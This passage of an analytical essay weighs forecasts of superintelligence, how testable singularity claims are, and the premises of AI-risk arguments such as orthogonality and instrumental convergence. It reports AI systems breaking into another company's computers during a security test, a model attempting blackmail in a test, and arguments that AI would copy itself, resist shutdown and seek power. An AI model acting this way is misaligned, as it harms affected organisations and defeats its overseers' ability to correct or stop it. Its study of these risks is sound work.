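The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they differ by 69 years. Researchers who estimated the probability for a given year also implied later dates than those who named the year for a given probability. In the survey one year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060.

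Researchers in the same survey also rated the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback would cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A small majority thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The idea is therefore not confined to a fringe, but people who build AI systems do not necessarily know much about returns to research, and those who measure such returns have not settled the question either.

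The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, a system must be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the two expert medians gives only a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent some time after that.

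On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the combined prediction in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Each question had about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The gap of nearly two decades between Metaculus and the expert panel is partly due to different definitions. The panel's definition requires AI to excel in every occupation, while the Metaculus questions specify particular tests. The participants also differ, and people who choose to forecast AI on a website may expect more from AI than others do.

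Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed older predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They found that more than a third of the dated predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that expert judgement about such dates is unreliable, as expected in a field where forecasters get almost no feedback. They also had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had made in 1999. The volunteers judged just over 40 per cent true or weakly true, while Kurzweil had counted 86 per cent as correct. The difference between the two scores shows how much a score depends on who assigns it. Most of these predictions were about ordinary technology, so they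 are weak evidence about his date for the Singularity.

### What one outcome can show

A single outcome rarely proves a probability forecast wrong. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 10 per cent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, while someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. If an event has probability *q*, the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

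We can also compare two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to the outcome by the probability the other gave. Suppose one gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the other gave it 10 per cent. If the event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the second by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5), and someone who trusted both equally beforehand should then give the second a 64 per cent chance of having had the better model. Each year without superintelligence is therefore evidence for the sceptics, but only weak evidence against people who gave it a modest probability. For example, the 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey was not much of a mistake, since the outcome favours even a forecaster who had said 1 per cent by only 1.1 to 1.

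Several outcomes provide more evidence than one, but only if they are largely independent. Three separate failures would favour the 10 per cent forecaster by almost 6 to 1. Ten forecasts about ten AI benchmarks, however, may all depend on whether the next generation of models is good, so getting all ten right can provide little more evidence than getting one right. Forecasts of superintelligence are even harder to score, because it arrives at most once. Forecasters therefore have to be judged on nearer questions, and someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about the returns to research ten years from now.

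### How short-range forecasts have turned out

Superforecasters and AI experts have both underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better, having given this result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored far better than either. The institute has since concluded that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

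Some sceptics have also changed their minds quickly. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, recounts that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed the output of current AI as "slop" and expected general AI to take another decade. By December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that they were transforming his profession. The podcaster Rob Wiblin admitted he had been wrong to conclude that AI was in a slump. Useful coding agents do not refute Karpathy's ten-year forecast, which has not yet come due. Twyman also reports Wiblin's warning against careless extrapolation, with the example that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal world economic output in early 2028.

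The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised people who had expected an intelligence explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, both were too cautious, and so was the AI Futures Project with its probability of less than 4 per cent. But METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. With four-fifths of that increase due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the uncertainty in METR's measurement also makes the score of his forecast uncertain.

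*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and the same team's 2026 models then underestimated the acceleration that the team now infers. These errors suggest that the forecast ranges were too narrow and that each new result moved the central dates a long way. Because the errors ran in both directions, readers cannot correct for them by assuming a constant bias.

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may never get a clear score. It applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the heads of several AI companies called for one in 2026. The milestone also depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Even a clear result would be only weak evidence for some forecasters over others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the probability somewhat below 50 per cent, while the AI Futures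 Project considers the event likely. If they mean 45 and 60 per cent, either outcome would favour one of them by less than 1.4 to 1. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would favour the 60 per cent forecast over a sceptic's 5 per cent by 12 to 1, but its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 2.4 to 1.

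## Whether the claims can be tested, and who bears the burden of proof

Anyone can check a forecast that gives a date once that date has passed. Many claims about superintelligence have no date or a very distant one, and critics have accused the people who make them of faith, theology and pseudoscience. Some of these claims are impossible to test, but others are only hard to test at present.

### The charge of faith

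The logician Selmer Bringsjord, who also argued that AI could never produce AI++, co-wrote *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), which distinguishes three attitudes to momentous things that nobody can see. Rationalists want a deductive proof, or at least a strong argument. Empiricists want to perceive the thing directly. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords find no good argument that the Singularity will occur within a century, and nobody has perceived it, so they conclude that believers are fideists. They say this may be acceptable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

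Their scheme leaves out most scientific reasoning. An epidemiologist who expects a flu epidemic next winter has not seen it and cannot prove that it will come, but records of earlier winters are good evidence. Trends in time horizons and estimates of *r* are evidence of the same general kind, though much weaker. To show that believers have no evidence, the Bringsjords would have to show that such data are worthless, not just that they fall short of proof.

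The Bringsjords also argued against the Singularity by observing that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language. This was fair in 2011, but today's language models converse far better than a toddler. If the machines' failure made the Singularity less likely, their success must make it at least a little more likely. The Bringsjords' own argument therefore implies that observations can count for or against the Singularity.

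People can still hold such a claim as an article of faith, by refusing to let any observation change their minds. We can only tell whether they are doing this by watching how they respond to failed predictions. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 leniently, which is a mild warning sign.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the expectation of transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs, which he says popular and technological culture spread as far as official American government reports. If he is right, many people would find the Singularity appealing with or without evidence, so its popularity is a poor reason to believe in it. But an idea's origin does not make it false. Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion partly out of religious conviction, and he found good ones.

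Eden complains that critics often attack film plots instead of researchers' proposals. Nearly all the serious writers he reviewed reject the story of malevolent robots rising against humanity, and some critics have attributed film plots to people who explicitly disown them. He takes the physicist Eric Chaisson more seriously. Chaisson compares galaxies, organisms and machines by the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. He accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think its arrival would matter more than earlier jumps in complexity. His criticism applies only to the supposed break in history, and the other parts of the claim could still be true.

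### Claims that no observation could refute

The table lists claims from both sides of the debate, with the observations that would count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People will some day build a superintelligence | Nothing could refute it, but many decades without progress would make it less likely |
| People will build one by 2045 | The end of 2045 without one |
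| Fully automated AI research would accelerate | Good estimates of *r* well below 1, or automated laboratories whose progress does not speed up |
| A hostile superintelligence would behave well until it could seize power | Open hostility from such a system while people could still stop it |
| Language models will never reach general intelligence | A language model that reaches it |
| No machine will ever really understand anything, whatever it does | Nothing |

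Only someone who makes the last claim has ruled out evidence in advance. The undated prediction of superintelligence has a less serious problem, which adding a deadline would fix. The claim about a hostile superintelligence is testable in principle, but people might learn that it is true only when they could no longer stop the system. Until then they must rely on indirect evidence from weaker systems, and the two sides disagree about how much that evidence is worth.

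### Whether stories of doom are unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences alien to ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, respond that a theory about how training shapes AI systems is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it predicts something about the systems we already have. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They compare the book's method to theology, because it derives the end of the world from long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that do not exist.

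The critics also argue that the evidence contradicts the theory. The book's examples include a model that tried blackmail in a test and a chatbot that turned antisemitic, and the critics reply that such behaviour is all too human, not alien. They add that if the theory were true, people would most naturally expect to catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. These points may be good, but they undercut the critics' main charge, that the theory is unfalsifiable. If existing systems count against the theory, it is falsifiable and is doing badly. The critics are left with the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how friendly language models would be, and explained it only afterwards.

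Whether friendly behaviour counts against the theory depends on what each side would have expected. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model trained to sound friendly will do so whatever its goals. If so, a friendly chatbot is about as likely whether they are right or wrong, and is therefore weak evidence either way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, we sensibly ignore the second possibility.

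Yudkowsky had already published a story with the opposite moral, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a salesman for a pyramid scheme points out that past investors got back 144 per cent of their money after two years, and calls it unscientific to expect anything else in future. His opponent replies that both predictions need some theory to connect the past with the future. The salesman's prediction is easier to falsify, because the opponent admits that the scheme might survive another two years, but that doesn't make it more probable. Similarly, a single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, even though the claim that it is fair is usually right.

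Yudkowsky is right about the logic. However, his story persuades us because we know how pyramid schemes end, and the story about cookies persuades us because we know what colleagues are like. Nobody has observed a population of superintelligences, so we can't use either story to estimate how often a friendly one would turn on people.

We can still fairly ask people who make these claims for predictions, and we should ask for more from those who are more confident. Astronomers who are sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can tell us beforehand where to point a telescope. Similarly, anyone who understands AI well enough to be 99 per cent certain of catastrophe ought to be able to predict something surprising about the years before it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 per cent chance claims to know much less, so we should expect fewer predictions from them.

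A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today means little. The commenter added that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour in weaker models, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Both sides could avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance on an experiment and on which results would support each view.

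The claims may also be hard to test because of the nature of the subject. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what a mathematical model would need to include to be informative about the arguments for it. They conclude that the dynamics behind the risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not the risk is real. This does not support the hypothesis, but it means the lack of a scientific demonstration is weak evidence of safety.

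### Sceptical claims under the same test

A single system could refute the claim that language models will never reach general intelligence, but only if the claim's defenders specify what counts as a language model and what such a model will be unable to do. Otherwise, they can raise the standard for general intelligence whenever a model meets the old one, or say that the successful system is no longer a language model because it also uses tools, search or some new kind of training.

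People have changed their standards for machine intelligence before. Eden recalls that in the 1970s most experts did not expect machines to play chess or the quiz game *Jeopardy!* well any time soon, and some said machines would never win. After machines won, people stopped treating these games as tests of intelligence. Eden also describes critics who regard each new capability as an insignificant application of existing technology. If a critic would say this about every future capability, no machine could refute that critic's view.

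Other sceptics claim to have proved that general AI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that it is impossible because the human brain and nervous system are too complex to model perfectly. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques and have not ruled out other kinds of theory. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander applies here too, since machine learning might produce general intelligence without a full model of the human mind.

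Evidence for scepticism can go out of date quickly. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites a test of how well AI systems teach themselves new skills, on which the best system scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July 2026 and humans score close to 100. Six weeks later, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), a new model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions. The higher score doesn't show that the model has general intelligence, but a sceptic who relies on a gap between AI and human scores should say beforehand what closing it would mean.

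Eighteen months before his essay of summer 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, which include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a legal brief without inventing cases and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In the essay, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus counts at most two that current AI can do. He is judging his own bet, and people may disagree about what deserves an Oscar, but if his scepticism turned out to be wrong, others would be able to tell.

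### Whether the singularity had arrived by July 2026

Marcus wrote his essay in response to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both said in July 2026 that we had reached the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spoken more cautiously in May of the "foothills of the singularity". As evidence, Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. As Marcus complains, neither he nor Altman defined the word, and whether we have reached the singularity depends on the definition.

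If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, the evidence is against claims that it has arrived. Break-ins and proofs show what AI systems can do, but they don't measure how fast those systems are improving AI. Even at the 1.7-times speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred later in the year, a year of progress takes about seven months, so years are not being compressed into months. Bostrom, whom The Week quotes, saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because it does not keep learning. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI which improves mainly by optimising itself is slowly arriving, but that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Good's ultraintelligent machine is even further away, since it must far surpass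 every human at everything, and Marcus calls the idea that it exists "laughable".

In Kurzweil's sense, people merge with machines, and they plainly haven't. In the mathematical sense some quantity becomes infinite, and none has.

The horizon sense is harder to judge. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument about Deep Blue's moves into a short proof that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Many other predictions remain possible, and he quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen's remark that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities. In 2026 forecasters often misjudged the pace of AI, sometimes badly, but they could still forecast, so we were not past the horizon in the strong version, which allows no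 predictions at all.

Journalists also use "Singularity" for a fifth idea, technological growth beyond human control. The main evidence offered for this was an incident in July, when an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI had started the test and that the company's ordinary safeguards were not in place. He says that people could still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Crowcroft blames incompetence, because the system should have been properly isolated. They are right that this was not runaway technology, but people did lose control of one system for a time, since OpenAI had not intended it to attack another company.

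Bostrom offered another reading, in which Altman could be right without anyone being able to tell. He said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the event horizon while everything seems the same. On this reading, the horizon marks a point of no return instead of a limit on prediction. We might have passed such a point, but Altman and Musk could not know it any better than Marcus could, so their statements would be guesses.

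The neuroscientist Anil Seth explained to Live Science why the impression of living at a turning point is poor evidence for one. The future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from any position on an exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's increase equals the current total, and the same was true ten years ago. To show that something new had begun in 2026, Altman or Musk would need evidence that AI had changed the growth rate.

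### Extraordinary claims and the choice of a prior

Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence because he considers the growth premise extraordinary. The principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence follows from probability theory. The odds on a claim after new evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose some evidence is 100 times as probable if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it is not. Someone who started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 9 per cent, and someone who started with 1 in 10 should put it at about 92 per cent. These two people agree about the strength of the evidence, but the principle cannot be used to decide which of them started with the right probability.

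The starting probability is called a prior, and forecasters often take it from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. One obvious reference class for AI is technology. Eden compares AI with nuclear energy and with genetic engineering, for which the 1975 Asilomar conference called for a temporary halt to certain experiments and recommended safety guidelines for continuing research. None of the many thousands of human inventions has wiped out humanity, and very few have visibly changed long-run economic growth, so an explosion is very improbable by this comparison.

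A believer in the Singularity can choose past changes in the rate of economic growth as a more favourable reference class. Farming and then industry each made the human economy grow many times as fast as before. Two such changes in about 10,000 years suggest a chance of roughly 2 per cent per century for the next one. The chance is much higher if we count doublings of the world economy instead of years, because the economy once took many centuries to double and now doubles many times in a century. We can't determine from the history which way of counting is right.

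The third comparison is with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Eden quotes Sandberg's remark that a "tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" allowed humans to leave the other apes behind. Two readers argued about this comparison in the comments on the forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. One gave a less than 0.001 per cent chance that a single AI agent would have more power than all humans and other AI agents combined within ten years, and noted that even Elon Musk's fortune was only 0.54 per cent of the value of all listed companies. The other replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals but could not dominate them until one further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc around the world.

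Part of the dispute is whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and increase in number without our permission. Comparing them with a new species assumes that they will, and comparing them with electricity assumes that they won't, so choosing between these reference classes cannot settle the dispute.

People who are unsure which comparison fits should give some weight to each, and even an unlikely comparison can then matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a new species is the right comparison for AI, and a 30 per cent chance that AI would come to dominate people if it is. This possibility alone adds 1.5 percentage points to their estimate of the overall probability. An estimate of 0.001 per cent therefore requires either near certainty that the comparison is wrong or strong reasons to think that ten years is too soon.

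In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) splits Vinge's claim into steps and assigns a probability to each. This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but their overall estimates can still differ widely. If reasonable people may give each of three steps anything from 10 to 90 per cent, their estimates for the whole can range from 0.1 to 73 per cent.

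In a criminal trial, the burden of proof falls on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is a particularly bad mistake, not because most defendants are innocent. Governments can use a rule like this to decide what to do when they are uncertain, but not to determine what is true. "There will be an intelligence explosion this century" and "there will be none" both go beyond the evidence, and anyone who asserts either with great confidence needs strong support for it.

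### Probabilities of extinction as a guide to policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a post on their blog AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so estimates can rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call expressing such judgements as percentages "pseudo-quantification", because a number makes speculation look like measurement.

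The criticism is strong where it concerns rare events. A forecaster's record on ordinary political questions can show that things they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time, but it is almost no help in judging whether their "1 per cent" should have been 0.01 per cent. Someone would have to check hundreds of comparable forecasts to tell the two apart, and for human extinction there are none to check. The forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction without any effect on their reputation.

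Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A commenter named Englander replied on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions would increase it. Englander added that this does not mean governments should restrict AI.

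This reply is correct, and an example shows its limits. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of a catastrophe and would cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when *p*/2 is more than 1/1,000, or *p* is more than 0.2 per cent. A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the policy is treating the risk as smaller than 0.2 per cent, even if it never mentions a number. Governments can avoid the judgement only for policies that would be worth having anyway, such as better computer security. For an expensive measure like a long pause in AI development, they have to judge whether the risk is above or below some threshold, but they don't need a precise estimate.

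### A study of the disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The following spring it brought people from both sides together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the project. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, and most of the eleven "sceptics" were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

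| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Concerned | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for this result.

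The organisers also asked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's mind. They focused on questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The question also left room for dispute. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the study on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether a system only had to start a new copy when someone deactivated an old one, or whether it had to infiltrate secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles part of the harder version, but a system that can break into a company's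 computers may not be able to survive there.

The dispute may be about facts that will emerge only after 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about how fast change will come. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

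The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these as differences of worldview, but they are largely differences over the choice of reference class again. Such a worldview is a prior, which evidence can change, though it may take a great deal. To move a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe were coming than if it were not, and no near-term question in the study came close to providing evidence that strong.

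The exact percentages do not represent specialists in general, because the study was small and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) has since given a peer-reviewed account of the study, but the forecasts still date from the spring of 2023, before most of the progress on which people now base their views.

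The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar median probabilities, 90 and 88 per cent, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. This suggests that their dispute was not mainly about AI's abilities. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how difficult it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

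## The further premises needed to conclude that superintelligence is dangerous

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about the danger, because the existence of a superintelligence does not entail that it will do anything in particular. A system that meets Bostrom's definition might have the same goals as the people who built it. It might only answer questions, or its operators might be able to switch it off at any time.

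An argument that superintelligence is dangerous must show that such harmless cases are impossible or unlikely. Most versions of the argument add four premises:

1. A highly intelligent system can have goals that are bad for people (orthogonality).
2. Most goals give such a system reasons to gain power and to stop people from switching it off (instrumental convergence).
3. Developers will fail to give the system safe goals.
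4. People will fail to control a system whose goals are unsafe.

None of these four premises involves an intelligence explosion. If all four are true, a superintelligence that human researchers built over many decades would be dangerous too, although slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Whether the systems will have goals

All four premises assume that the system has goals and acts on them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. A utility maximiser scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. A thermostat also pushes towards a goal, but it doesn't acquire resources to help reach it. Grace calls everything short of a perfect maximiser, including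 people, a "pseudo-agent". A household robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for new ways to make the house tidier.

One argument for expecting advanced systems to be maximisers is that agents that don't maximise utility can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the original fruit and three pennies less. Advanced systems would supposedly remove such preferences and come to behave like maximisers. In their review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report that this inference is disputed, because the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility is less direct than it looks. Grace adds that a system that repairs one inconsistency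 may create another, and that nobody knows how quickly such repairs would happen.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the more practical argument that many tasks people want done require making and carrying out plans, so companies will build systems that plan, or training will produce them unintentionally. Companies now sell coding agents that work towards an objective for hours, which supports this prediction. It also counts against a possible future Grace described, in which customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as a picture generator. But finishing an assigned task is very different from maximising something across the whole world, and customers have reason to avoid systems that do damage while following instructions.

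### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligent AI wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth, including its people, into them.

The support for the thesis is conceptual. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. If its designers make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing, but it will not discover that winning is the right thing to do or that it should be reducing poverty instead.

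The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals might still go together in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theorists build into their models from the start. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from the thesis that a superintelligence would probably have a bizarre goal, but it does not refute the thesis, because a strong connection between intelligence and values would still allow exceptions.

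Orthogonality therefore rules out only the inference that a superintelligence would be good because it would be intelligent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has noted that safety depends on the goals that future systems actually develop, which human intentions and training data will constrain. A reason to expect bad goals has to come from how developers train AI.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

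Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for the danger of superintelligence is invalid. They reconstruct it with two premises. The singularity premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think the two are true only in different senses of "intelligence", so the conclusion does not follow.

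According to Müller and Cannon, the singularity premise is about a greater degree of the general intelligence that people have, which lets them step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that the agent never questions. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

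They argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not fix the argument. If the sense is general, orthogonality becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and drop it, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If the sense is instrumental, the singularity premise becomes doubtful. Go programs are far better than any human at finding means to their goal, but they threaten nobody because they only evaluate moves on the board.

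Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon consider this line between the thoughts it can and cannot have arbitrary.

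But there is a principled way to draw the distinction. Suppose the program chooses whatever most improves its chances of winning. Being turned off would change those chances, so the program has a reason to take it into account. Whether bribing an opponent is dishonourable does not change them, except through the program's reputation. The program may answer this moral question correctly without the answer affecting what it does. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, and an agent can have true beliefs about ethics that do not affect its goals. To find ways of winning beyond the board, the program must know a great deal about the world, but it does not have to be willing to give up the goal of winning.

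Instrumental ability can therefore satisfy both premises if it is broad enough. Bales and colleagues state the argument this way, replacing superintelligence with "supercapability", which is great skill at tasks useful for gaining power, such as developing weapons, spreading misinformation or making money on the stock market. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI shows that broad ability and a fixed goal are at least compatible, since, as Müller and Cannon acknowledge, it cannot revise what it is rewarded for. But nobody could build AIXI, so it is weak evidence about real systems.

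Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. They allow that a system might know what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but say that this assumption needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The assumption does need a defence, because some philosophers, including Kant, have thought that insight into what is right brings motivation with it. But showing that an argument can do without one of its premises is not an objection to the argument. Müller and Cannon also consider whether relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, could save the argument. The reply above does not depend on relativism, since there could be moral truths that the Go program knows and ignores.

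Müller and Cannon also observe that people reflect on their goals and change them. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals. Human reflection usually consists of weighing one thing we care about against another, and a system with a single final goal would have nothing to weigh it against. A language model trained on human writing may be more like us in this respect than a Go program is. Müller and Cannon have therefore not shown that the argument must equivocate, but they do raise the open question of whether real systems would keep their goals after reflecting on them and, if not, whether the new goals would be better.

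### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as self-preservation and resources, because these increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for a wide range of goals and situations. For example, a robot cannot complete its task, whatever it is, after someone switches it off. An AI system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power.

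In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

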